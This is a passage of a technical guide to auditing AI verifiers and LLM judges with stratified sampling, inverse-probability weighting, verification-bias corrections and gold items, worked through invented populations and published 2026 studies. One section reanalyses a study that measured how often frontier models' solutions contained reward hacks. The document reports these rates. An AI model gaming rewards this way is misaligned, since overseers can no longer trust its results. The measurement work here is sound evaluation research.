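Neyman allocation requires an estimate of each stratum's standard deviation, which an auditor can get from a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* labels ten outputs from each stratum and uses the estimates from those to allocate the remaining labels. It adds 0.5 to the count of each of the two outcomes before calculating the standard deviations. Otherwise, if all ten pilot traces in a stratum were sound, the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the stratum would get no further labels.

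In the invented population, all ten unflagged traces would be sound in 82% of pilots. With the adjustment, if eight of the ten flagged traces were flawed, the auditor would assign the other 380 labels to 36 flagged and 344 unflagged traces.

Simply pooling the pilot with the later labels can bias the estimate, because the pilot's results determined how many later labels each stratum received. The researchers instead count the pilot outputs as known and use only the second round to estimate the rest. On the invented population, this gives a standard error of about 0.79 points, compared with 0.82 for proportional allocation. The advantage disappears if one of the ten unflagged traces in the pilot is flawed, which would happen in one pilot out of six.

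Another model can supply the guess instead. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) describes a method that measures how much the meaning of a substitute model's answers varies, then uses that measure both to group questions and to replace the unknown standard deviations. As with an inaccurate verifier, a poor substitute makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

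An auditor who trusts the verifier too much will label too few unflagged traces. Suppose the auditor of the invented population believes that only 0.1% of unflagged traces are flawed, when the true figure is 2%. Neyman allocation based on that belief gives 160 labels to the flagged traces and 240 to the unflagged ones. The error in the prevalence estimate is then 0.87 points, which is worse than with proportional allocation.

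*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in real evaluation data. The researchers hid existing human judgments and revealed only those that each sampling method selected. Unequal allocation reduced the error on some datasets but increased it on others, where the automatic scores indicated high confidence but human judgments still varied.

Pilots gave mixed results too. Liu and colleagues pulled the quotas learned from a pilot towards quotas based on the automatic scores alone. This reduced the average squared error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on human preference data. For the question-answering systems, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within groups of similar scores, and adopting something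 more elaborate only with evidence that it helps.

The possible gain from sampling strata at different rates is often modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examined a design with two strata, where a model's ratings predicted human ratings much better in one than in the other. Even with this gap, using different rates reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%. In the invented population, switching from proportional to Neyman allocation saves about 12%.

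Neyman allocation sometimes offers almost no gain over proportional allocation. With Ren and colleagues' panel, 66% of flagged traces and 20% of unflagged traces were flawed, which gives standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.40. If the panel had flagged 1,000 traces out of 10,000, Neyman allocation would assign 47 of 400 labels to the flagged traces, and proportional allocation would assign 40. Neyman allocation helps when a verifier is very reliable on one group of traces and unreliable on another.

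### Equal allocation with very uneven strata

Equal allocation still beat simple random sampling on the invented population, but it did far worse in a simulation on real data. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of them correctly and stated how confident it was in each answer. The paper sorted the answers into five confidence bands, merged neighbouring bands until each contained at least 25 answers, and simulated audits of 200 labels, repeating each one 5,000 times.

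The typical error in the estimated accuracy (the square root of the average squared error) was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was considerably worse than not stratifying. Equal allocation would have needed nearly 700 labels to match proportional allocation.

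This happened because the model's stated confidence was concentrated at one end of the scale, so a few bands held most of the answers and the others were nearly empty. Splitting 200 labels equally among five bands would give the largest band 40, however much of the population it contained. The small bands used up labels but hardly affected the overall accuracy.

This penalty may be a different size in an audit of a verifier. The simulation's strata came from the model's assessments of its own answers, which may separate right from wrong much less sharply than a verifier separates sound traces from flawed ones. The researchers checked final answers against an answer key, so the simulated reviewers never made mistakes or disagreed. The Neyman figure is also a best case, because the researchers calculated the allocation from the true standard deviations.

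Equal allocation is still risky when strata differ greatly in size and the auditor wants one overall figure. This applies particularly to verifiers with many labels. Bourigault's verifier has nine error labels plus "valid", so an equal split of 350 traces would give 35 to each outcome, including outcomes that hardly affect the total.

### How many traces a rare label needs

Researchers oversample rare labels because precision for a label depends on the number of traces carrying that label, whatever the size of the whole audit. For a margin of error m, the required number is roughly

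n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

If precision is about 80%, a margin of ten points requires 62 traces and a margin of five points requires 246. If the auditor can't estimate precision in advance, the safe assumption is 50%, which requires 97 traces for a margin of ten points.

The formula is unreliable for small numbers, so it is better to look at the interval directly. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives these 95% intervals when annotators confirm 80% of a label's traces:

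| Traces with the label | Confirmed | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

With 10 or 20 traces, an auditor can detect a label that is nearly always wrong but not much else. Fifty traces give a usable rough estimate of precision. The auditor needs about 100 before an observed precision of 80% rules out a true value of 70%.

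Published audits often use sample sizes like those in the upper rows. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one author blindly checked a tenth of the items in each validation task. Precision for detecting apologies was 88.9%, with an interval from 67.2% to 96.9%. Those figures correspond to 16 confirmed cases out of 18, so up to a third of the detected apologies could be false.

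The same audit had a worse gap in another task. The list for that task was sorted by category, and the tenth that the author read came from a single category, so the categories that led the corrected results were never checked. A guaranteed quota for each category would have prevented this.

Bourigault had good reason to oversample temporal, intervention and unit/scale labels. Among the 1,740 traces that the verifier found invalid, transition errors made up 28%, state errors 22%, relation errors 15% and force errors 12%. That leaves 23% for the other five labels, including the three oversampled ones. A proportional sample of 350 traces would include, on average, at most 16 for each of those five labels, even if every sampled trace were invalid.

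The published results do not show whether the extra reading was enough. Of the three oversampled labels, Bourigault reports figures only for unit/scale. Without a measured precision for the temporal and intervention labels, readers cannot apply the protocol's rules for deciding how far to trust them. Bourigault reports a precision of 0.72 for unit/scale, but not the number of traces behind it. The interval would be 52% to 86% if 18 of 25 traces were confirmed, and 63% to 80% if 72 of 100 were.

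An audit of this size could not have covered every label well. Sixty-two traces for each of nine error labels would come to 558, not counting unflagged traces. The auditor has to read more traces, accept wide intervals, or combine labels.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example of merging a rare category with another. Experts checked a model judge on 135 items for each of its scores, 15 from each of nine models, spread as evenly as possible over the levels the judge could assign. The judge had given the lowest level of one score on only about two tasks, so the researchers merged it with the next level up. For a score with four levels, this gives about 34 items per level, enough for a rough check. After merging, the researchers can't assess the judge separately on the rare level.

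If a rare label has too few traces to fill its quota, annotators can read all of them. The measured precision then has no sampling error for those traces, but it is still an uncertain estimate of the label's precision on future outputs.

Some extra traces are uninformative. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) describes an automated audit of 1,000 reasoning traces about possible money laundering, with quotas for four kinds of outcome. One group was 278 traces labeled as naming the wrong laundering scheme, but 112 of them had no reference scheme to compare with, so the label alone could not establish the error. An auditor who needs 100 usable cases has to check how many can be settled before setting the quota.

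Recall is harder to plan for than precision because it also depends on flawed traces the verifier missed, which nobody can list in advance.

### One balanced sample or two separate ones

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, chose equal allocation for an audit of 400 items. They studied what language models claim about users after learning only three facts about them. A judge, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted 143,616 claims into four classes: grounded in the facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype, or fabricated. A human annotator then labelled 100 claims from each predicted class without seeing the judge's label. The shares below are averages over the 12 models tested:

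| Predicted class | Share of claims | Confirmed out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 25.9% | 99 | 95% to 100% |
| Reasonable | 32.5% | 79 | 70% to 86% |
| Stereotype | 10.5% | 85 | 77% to 91% |
| Fabricated | 31.1% | 96 | 90% to 98% |

The researchers said they split the sample equally to make precision directly comparable across classes, and the design achieves that. The judge's "reasonable" labels were clearly less reliable than its "grounded" or "fabricated" labels. A proportional sample would have included about 42 stereotype claims, and the interval for that class would have been about 50% wider.

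Equal allocation made the overall estimate only slightly less certain here because the classes were fairly similar in size. The standard error of the judge's overall precision is about 1.5 points, and proportional allocation would have reduced it only to 1.4. The sample is far too small to show whether the judge is stricter with some models than with others, because 100 claims per class spread over 12 models leaves about eight per model in each class. Sun and colleagues still rank the models by the judge's labels, which put the share of claims that go beyond the evidence between 35.1% and 48.7%.

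Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, instead describe a protocol with two samples from the GSM8K test set. They trained small language models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator, and wanted to know how often each kind of error occurred and why. They use a simple random sample to estimate the proportions of errors. The second sample is stratified by whether the answer was correct, whether the problem required the calculator, and how long the reasoning was. They use it to examine particular failures and find faults in the automatic scoring used for training.

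A random sample alone would have contained too few failures to study well. The final version of their main test model answered 86% of the problems correctly, so 200 random traces would have included about 28 with wrong answers. Dixit and colleagues distinguish 11 kinds of error, which would leave two or three examples of each on average.

Keeping the samples separate makes mistakes in the analysis less likely, because the proportions in the random sample need no weights and readers can easily see which figures describe the population. The money-laundering audit, by contrast, included only nine traces in which the model had correctly judged a case benign, because it used such traces only to fill leftover places. *AMLworld-Compact* warns that the audit's counts are not population shares.

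Keeping the two samples separate makes the estimate of prevalence less certain, though. Suppose the auditor of the invented population spends 200 labels on a simple random sample and 200 on flagged traces. The estimate of precision is about as good as with the 200/200 stratified design, but the standard error of prevalence from the random sample alone is 1.7 points, compared with 0.95. An auditor who has recorded every trace's predicted label can remove nearly all of this extra error by merging the samples and weighting the results.

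Using two samples makes the most sense when researchers don't yet know which kinds of failure to look for, because they can change the diagnostic sample as new kinds turn up while keeping the random sample fixed. Annotators should read the two samples shuffled together, since a batch of mostly flawed traces may change how strictly they judge.

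## Turning an oversampled audit into estimates for all outputs

An auditor who has oversampled flagged traces must correct for the oversampling before drawing conclusions about the population. In the previous section's invented population, a verifier flagged 500 of 10,000 traces, and people read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. If the sample mirrors each stratum exactly, they find 160 flawed traces among the flagged ones and 4 among the unflagged. Simple counting gives a flaw rate of 41% and a recall of 97.6%, but the true flaw rate is 5.9% and the verifier caught 67.8% of the flawed traces.

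### Weighting by inclusion probability

The auditor drew 200 of the 500 flagged traces, so each had an inclusion probability of 40% and represents 2.5 traces in the population. Each unflagged trace had a probability of 2.1% and represents 47.5. Multiplying the flawed traces by these weights recovers the true total:

160 × 2.5 + 4 × 47.5 = 400 + 190 = 590

The same calculation works for any sample with known inclusion probabilities:

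estimated prevalence = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

The sum runs over the audited traces, where yᵢ is 1 if people found trace i flawed and 0 if they found it sound, and πᵢ is the trace's inclusion probability. This is the inverse-probability-weighted, or Horvitz–Thompson, estimator. It is unbiased as long as every trace in the population had some chance of selection. To estimate recall, the auditor adds up the weights (1/πᵢ) of the flawed traces that the verifier flagged and divides by the total weight of all the flawed traces.

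For a stratified audit, the variance of the estimate follows from the standard error in the previous section, with the finite population correction included and the flaw rates taken from the sample:

variance = Σ (Nₕ/N)² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / (nₕ − 1)

Here pₕ is the share of audited traces in stratum h that people found flawed. For the 200/200 audit, the standard error is 0.94 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 7.7%. The unflagged stratum contributes nearly 99% of the variance because each of its traces has such a large weight.

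### Which measures survive sampling by predicted label

Weighting changes some of the verifier's scores a great deal and leaves others alone:

| Measure | Raw count | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 41% | 5.9% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate among unflagged traces | 2% | 2% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 97.6% | 67.8% |
| Specificity | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.72 |

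Precision survives, as before, because it depends on flagged traces alone. The miss rate survives because it depends only on unflagged ones.

Recall combines both strata. With n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged traces in the audit, the expected raw figure is roughly

raw recall = precision × n₁ / (precision × n₁ + miss rate × n₀)

An auditor can therefore raise raw recall just by reading more flagged traces. With 380 flagged and 20 unflagged traces, raw recall would be almost 100%. Raw specificity falls, because oversampling flagged traces also oversamples false alarms. Raw F1 is wrong too, because it is calculated from recall.

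Auditors who read only flagged traces can't use weights to estimate results for all outputs, since the unflagged traces had no chance of selection. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, and ran them on real conversations. They had people check only the flagged responses, which they say lets them estimate precision but not recall or prevalence.

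Only 2.7% of the machine labels were positive in a separate set of synthetic conversations, so Akpinar and colleagues balanced the classes when choosing responses for human labelling. A model judge agreed with the human annotator on 92.4% of those labels, but they warn that this figure describes agreement under targeted sampling, not accuracy in the population. The same caution applies to their best detector's recall of 0.76, because the test set was held out from the same targeted sample.

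### Recall when people find only four missed flaws

Weighting removes the bias from the recall estimate but leaves a large random error. The estimate of 67.8% depends on people finding four flawed traces among 200 unflagged ones. If they had found three, the estimate would be 74%, and if they had found five, it would be 63%.

If 4 of 200 sampled unflagged traces are flawed, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of 0.8% to 5.0% for the share of all unflagged traces that are flawed. For 9,500 unflagged traces, that interval corresponds to between 74 and 478 flaws the verifier missed. If it caught 400, its recall could be anywhere from about 46% to 84%.

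Slightly under 2% of such audits would find no flaws among the unflagged traces. The weighted estimate of recall would then be 100%, but the upper limit on the miss rate would still be 1.9%, which allows about 180 missed flaws and a recall as low as 69%.

The auditor would need to read about 950 unflagged traces to estimate recall to within ten points either way. It may take less work to find a second signal that separates the suspicious unflagged traces from the rest. Suppose another verifier picks out 500 of the 9,500 unflagged traces, including 150 of the 190 with missed flaws. Reading 100 traces from that group and 100 from the remaining 9,000 would reduce the margin of error on recall from about 21 points to 14.

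### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone audited language models. Doctors usually send patients with a positive screening result for a definitive test, such as a biopsy, but send few of those with a negative result. If researchers then calculate the screening test's sensitivity only from patients who had both tests, they overstate it, an error called verification bias.

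*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. If the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same imaging result, weighting gives estimates for all 500 patients of 57% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

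Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the method uses the proportions observed in verified patients to calculate how many of the unverified ones would be expected to have the condition. For an audit, the correction is

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged traces in the population, p₁ is precision and p₀ is the miss rate. With random sampling in two strata, this is the weighted estimate of recall in another form.

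Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply it to heart scans from 2,688 patients. Only 471 of them then had an angiogram, an invasive test that settles whether the coronary arteries are narrowed. This group included 30% of the patients with positive scans and 3.5% of those with negative scans. The correction lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and raised its estimated specificity from 14.4% to 59.2%. The estimated share of positive scans that were right stayed at 45.7%.

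They also give a formula for the standard error of the corrected sensitivity, here in the terms of an audit:

standard error = R(1 − R) × √( N/(N₁N₀) + s₁/(f₁n₁) + s₀/(f₀n₀) )

R is estimated recall, and f and s are the numbers of flawed and sound traces that people found among the n they read in each stratum. For the invented population, the three terms under the root are 0.002, 0.001 and 0.245, and the last is large because f₀ is only 4. The interval runs from 46% to 89%, similar to the one from Wilson's method but symmetrical around the estimate. Symmetrical intervals are hard to trust with so few cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation in which the corrections failed when there were few false negatives. In the heart-scan data, only five verified patients with negative scans had the disease.

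The correction also requires that the decision to verify a patient depend only on the test result and other recorded facts, not on the disease itself. Doctors may violate this condition by sending patients who look ill for further tests. When Arifin and Yusof used a method that allows for such choices, their estimate of sensitivity fell further, to 71%.

Drawing traces at random meets the requirement at first, but the audit can stop meeting it if annotators skip the traces they find hardest to judge. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested both situations in simulations of algorithms that search health records, where reviewers checked every positive case and a sample of the negatives. Across 162 scenarios, accounting for the sampling design removed nearly all the bias, leaving estimated sensitivity about half a percentage point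 too high. When the chance of review also depended on the true diagnosis, estimated sensitivity was too low and its confidence intervals missed the true value more often.

### What weighting could change in World Models in Words

Bourigault does not say whether the published recall and F1 scores are weighted. Weighting could change how the protocol classifies some labels, because a label needs an F1 of at least 0.70 to count as primary evidence and at least 0.50 to be used in comparing models.

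The verifier's published precision on unit/scale errors is 0.72 and its recall is 0.64, for an F1 of 0.68. Suppose these figures are unweighted, and that traces flagged for unit/scale errors were twice as likely to be sampled as traces in which annotators found errors the verifier had missed. Each missed error should then count double, which lowers recall to 0.47 and F1 to 0.57. If the flagged traces were three times as likely to be sampled, F1 would be 0.49, and the label would be fit only for qualitative discussion.

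Transition errors were not on the list for oversampling, but a twofold difference in inclusion probability would lower their F1 from 0.78 to 0.69, just below the limit for primary evidence. The F1 scores for state and faithfulness errors would stay above 0.70.

### Ren and colleagues: correcting an enriched sample

Ren and colleagues oversampled suspected hacks when choosing the 300 solutions for experts to label. An early version of their verifier, which used a single language model instead of the later panel, first sorted solutions into flagged and clean. They aimed to draw 17 flagged and 17 clean solutions for each of three answering models in each of three subjects. When a group had fewer than 17 flagged solutions, they took all of them and added more clean ones. The final sample had 107 flagged and 193 clean solutions.

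An appendix explains that the raw rate of hacks in this sample does not estimate the rate in the corpus, and gives a correction:

estimated hack rate = precision × F + miss rate × (1 − F)

F is the share of solutions in the whole corpus that the early verifier flagged. The formula is the weighted estimator for two strata. The researchers applied it separately to each model and subject, and reported the results by subject for the three models combined.

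Their published precision and miss rates make it possible to check the results. In mathematics, experts confirmed 76.5% of the flags and found hacks in 14.0% of the clean solutions, so the estimate should be 0.765 × 0.31 + 0.140 × 0.69, or about 33%. The table compares this calculation with the published correction:

| | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, share of the audit sample | 50% | 28% | 28% |
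| Flagged, share of the corpus | 31% | 13% | 21% |
| Hacks in the sample, raw | 45.9% | 26.5% | 33.0% |
| Corrected, as published | 37% | 22% | 38% |
| Corrected, from subject-level rates | 33% | 22% | 33% |

The published figure for physics matches, but those for mathematics and chemistry are four or five points higher. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, and neither can averaging over the three models if they all have the same precision and miss rate, because the formula is linear. The researchers probably used separate rates for each model, which would make sense because they sampled the models equally rather than in proportion to the corpus. Those rates would be very noisy, since each precision would be based on at most 17 flagged solutions. Even the subject-level estimates have margins of error of eight or nine points, so the two sets of results don't conflict, and the corrected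 rates are best read as rough figures.

The main text reports that experts confirmed "substantial hacking on frontier items", with an overall rate of 35.2%, but this is the raw rate in the enriched sample. With the three subjects weighted equally, the corrected overall rate is about 29% by the subject-level calculation and 32% by the published estimates. The main text therefore overstates the rate moderately overall, and more in mathematics, where flagged solutions made up half the sample. In chemistry, enrichment made little difference because the early verifier separated hacks from honest solutions poorly. Experts found hacks in 46% of its flagged solutions and 30% of its clean ones.

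Recall changes more. The early verifier caught 85% of the hacks in the mathematics sample, 56% in physics and 38% in chemistry. Weighting to the corpus lowers those figures to about 71%, 32% and 29%. The final panel's published recall of 61% comes from the same enriched sample, so the panel may well catch a smaller share of hacks in the corpus.

Ren and colleagues conclude from the panel's misses that all their reported hack rates are lower bounds. The weighted results support this for the three models in the sample, at least with the early verifier, which had more missed hacks than false flags in every subject. Experts labelled no outputs from the other eight models. If the panel had the same error rates on those models as in the sample, it would overcount hacks for any model whose true hack rate was below about 30%.

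### MOSAIC: from 69% to 97.8%

Tsang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger correction in *MOSAIC*. Their benchmark tests whether models can answer questions about long conversations with images, video and audio. They generated the questions and evidence automatically, then asked a model to answer 864 candidate questions from the relevant evidence. It succeeded on 745 and failed on 119.

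Three people reviewed 100 of these questions, including 70 that the model had failed. On average, they judged the benchmark's own answer correct for 69.0% of the 100. This figure is a poor estimate for the benchmark as a whole, because the failed questions had a 59% chance of selection and the others only 4%. The reviewers approved the answers to all 30 questions that the model had passed and to 55.7% of those it had failed.

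Two annotators then checked another 100 questions that the model had passed. This brought the approval rate for that group to 97.7% over 130 questions. Weighting both groups by their share of the 864 candidates gives an overall approval rate of about 92%.

The published estimate is 97.8% because Tsang and colleagues calculated it for the 784 answerable questions they released. They had already removed most of the failed questions, along with five that the model had passed. Of the 119 failures, they kept 44 that reviewers had rescued, rejected 26 after review, and dropped the 49 that nobody reviewed. So weighting accounts for the rise from 69% to about 92%, and the removal of questions accounts for the rest. Both steps are legitimate, since users of the benchmark will see only the released questions, but the two published percentages describe different sets of questions.

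The estimate also counts all 44 rescued questions as correct. The researchers used a lenient rule, excluding a failed question only if all three reviewers judged its evidence invalid. In the first review, two of the three reviewers approved the answers to only 35 and 36 of the 70 failed questions, so each must have rejected at least eight of the 44. On the most favourable reading of those first judgments, 87% of the rescued answers were correct. Using that figure lowers the overall estimate only to 97.1%, because the rescued questions make up less than 6% of the release.

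### Correcting the verifier's totals

Researchers often have a verifier's verdict on every output and want to know how far the total is off. If they audited a random sample from each predicted label, they can calculate this with the formula that Ren and colleagues used. Two other methods are common, and they have different requirements for the audited sample.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described one for medical screening in 1978. The share of traces a verifier flags depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and solving that relation for prevalence gives

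prevalence = (F + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues recommend this formula for language models that act as judges. Prediction-powered inference, a newer family of methods, instead measures the verifier's average error in the audit and adds it to the total:

prevalence = F + (share flawed in the audit − share flagged in the audit)

The invented population shows what happens when an auditor puts raw counts from the 200/200 audit into each formula:

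| Method | Result from raw counts | What has to match between the audit and the population |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 5.9% | The share of flawed traces within each predicted label |
| Rogan–Gladen | −14.8% | The verifier's sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference | −4.0% | The verifier's average error |

An auditor who gets a negative prevalence can tell that something has gone wrong, but with a less extreme sample, the error could produce a believable number. If the auditor weights the audit first, all three methods give 5.9%.

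The Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage when prevalence changes after the audit. Suppose 1,180 of the following month's 10,000 traces are flawed, twice as many as before, and the verifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The verifier flags about 894 traces. The old precision and miss rate give an estimate of 9.0%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true 11.8%. Precision is higher in the new month because more of the traces are flawed.

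Lee and colleagues base their argument on this property. They point out that researchers often collect human labels once and reuse them on later data with a different share of correct answers. In their simulation, the true accuracy was 50% in the data of interest but varied from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the other corrections were biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

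That argument applies to samples that researchers choose by true label, such as a set with equal numbers of known correct and known incorrect answers. An audit stratified by predicted label instead preserves the share of flawed traces within each label but distorts sensitivity and specificity, so it violates the condition that Lee and colleagues rely on.

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between models and between kinds of problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can in principle reuse one set of Rogan–Gladen error rates for several models if the judge behaves the same way on all of them. This assumption fails in Ren's results. The panel wrongly flagged 17% of the honest solutions in the expert-labelled sample, but it flagged only 12.3% of all the solutions by one model, Kimi-K3, so the formula would give that model a hack rate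 of about −10%. On easy problems the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far below 17%.

### The uncertainty in a corrected total

When the verifier's error rates come from human labels, their uncertainty carries over into the corrected prevalence. Lee and colleagues give this approximation, with prevalence written as θ, sensitivity as Se and specificity as Sp:

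variance = [ F(1 − F)/n + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of traces the verifier processed, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of truly flawed and truly sound traces that people labelled. Running the verifier on more traces shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires more human labels.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, can matter more than the sample size. It is close to 1 for an excellent verifier and 0 for one that flags flawed and sound traces equally often. For Ren's panel, it is 0.44 in the expert-labelled sample, so the correction more than doubles any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that as the denominator approaches 0, the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

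Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two model responses. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and used a tenth of the human votes to correct its judgments. The 95% intervals for six models' win rates were reliable, containing the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference and its stratified form

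Prediction-powered inference works best when the verifier's mistakes vary less than the human labels do. In a simple random sample of 400 from the invented population, estimating prevalence from human labels alone gives a standard error of 1.18 points. Adding the verifier's average error to its total lowers the standard error to 0.85 points.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the auditor decide how heavily to rely on the verifier:

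prevalence = share flawed in the audit + λ × (F − share flagged in the audit)

Setting λ to 0 leaves out the verifier, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The best value here is 0.78, which equals precision minus the miss rate. It lowers the standard error to 0.82 points, the same as a stratified sample with proportional allocation. To reach that standard error with human labels alone, the auditor would need to read more than 800 traces instead of 400. In practice the auditor has to estimate λ from the audit, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out in its review of the method that this can add considerable uncertainty when there are few labels.

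Both versions assume that the audit is a simple random sample of the population. For an audit with strata, Fisch and colleagues proposed a stratified form in 2024. The auditor corrects the verifier's total separately in each stratum and then combines the results by stratum size:

prevalence = Σ (Nₕ/N) × [ Fₕ + (share flawed − share flagged, in the audited traces of stratum h) ]

If the strata are the predicted labels themselves, this adds nothing to ordinary weighting. Every trace in a stratum has the same verdict, so the two flagged shares in the formula are equal (both 1 in the flagged stratum and both 0 in the unflagged one) and cancel out. The formula then reduces to the share of flawed traces in each stratum, multiplied by the stratum's size. Koomullil's machine labels added little after stratification for the same reason.

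The stratified form is more useful when the strata are something else, such as models or scenario families, or when the verifier gives a probability instead of a yes or no. An auditor who draws 50 random traces from each of seven models could use it to correct each model's flagged share separately, without assuming that the verifier performs the same on every model. With 50 labels per model, though, each corrected rate would be fairly uncertain.

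### Six pairs out of 56

A corrected verifier is worthwhile only if it requires fewer human labels than reading a random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested this on MMLU-Pro with eight models, each judging the answers of the other seven. For each of the 56 pairs, the researchers calculated how many human labels it would take to estimate the answering model's accuracy from a random sample alone and from the judge's verdicts with a Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge saved labels in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

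Many of the judges looked good by ordinary measures such as accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as using a random sample alone. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would be almost as accurate but useless for the correction. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where 89% of the judgments were right and the estimate needed about 31% fewer human labels.

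Lee and colleagues found similar results. None of seven judges on Chatbot Arena did better than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. By their analysis, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both to do better than human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are flawed. If one output in ten is flawed, it must exceed about 93% on both.

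Even the six successes may be overstated, because the calculation assumed unlimited free verdicts from each judge and the ideal mix of human-labelled correct and incorrect answers. When the researchers included the cost of running the judge, using it saved money only if a human label cost more than $0.09 in the best pair and $21.55 in the worst of the six. An expert's verdict on a long trace could easily cost more than that, but the judge would also cost more to run because it would have to process far more text than for a multiple-choice answer.

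The ideal mix of labels is harder to get when flaws are rare. By the same formula, the verifier in the invented population would reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a third. But with 400 labels, the ideal mix includes about 89 truly flawed traces. Since only 5.9% of traces are flawed, people would have to read about 1,500 random ones to find that many. They could find them much faster among the flagged traces, but the verifier has by definition caught every flaw there, so its sensitivity measured on those traces would be 100%.

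## Known-answer items hidden among the audited ones

The estimates in the previous section treat the annotators' labels as correct. To test this, an auditor can hide known-answer items among the audited traces and drop the labels of any annotator who gets too many of them wrong.

The technique comes from crowdsourcing, where researchers pay large numbers of strangers online to label data. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call it the most common form of quality control there. According to Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, platforms use known-answer questions at two points. A quiz before the work starts keeps out people who can't do the task. Questions hidden in the work catch people who later do it badly. The platform typically throws away everything those people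 labelled and pays others to redo it.

### Making, placing and scoring gold items

One way to make gold items is to have several experts label real traces independently and keep the traces on which they agree. These items blend in well because the audited models wrote them, but labeling them is slow. Pandit and colleagues' graders took two and a half hours per solution. At that pace, two experts would need a combined 250 hours to label the same 50 items.

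Constructed sound traces take much less work to produce. The 200 reference traces in Bourigault's dataset come from templates. A program fills in the numbers for a scene, and a check specific to the scenario family recomputes the requested quantity from the variables in the trace. The 50 gold-check items in the human audit presumably come from this set.

An auditor can make flawed items by planting one error in a sound trace. Bourigault's software has 25 functions that do this, covering all nine error labels. One reverses the direction of a force, another replaces metres with centimetres, and another swaps the initial and resulting states. The software, which altered copies for training models, could also have supplied flawed gold items for the audit.

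The auditor has to decide whether to change the rest of the trace to match the planted error. Suppose a trace describes a block sliding down a rough slope, and the auditor reverses the friction force so that it points downhill. If everything else stays the same, the stated acceleration no longer fits the forces, and an annotator may notice the contradiction without thinking much about friction. If the auditor recalculates the acceleration, the trace becomes consistent but its answer becomes wrong. Annotators who can see the reference answer, as Bourigault's could, will then know immediately that something is wrong. It is probably best to include both kinds of item.

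Checco and colleagues describe the default settings for gold questions on Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform. Workers started with a quiz of ten gold questions. After that, each page had nine ordinary questions and one gold question, and workers had to answer at least 70% of the gold questions correctly. No worker saw the same gold question twice.

Putting one gold item on every page creates a regular pattern, which makes it easier for annotators to guess which items are gold. In an audit of 400 traces, placing the gold items at random is safer, as long as every session contains several. The auditor can then see whether an annotator's accuracy falls as they tire.

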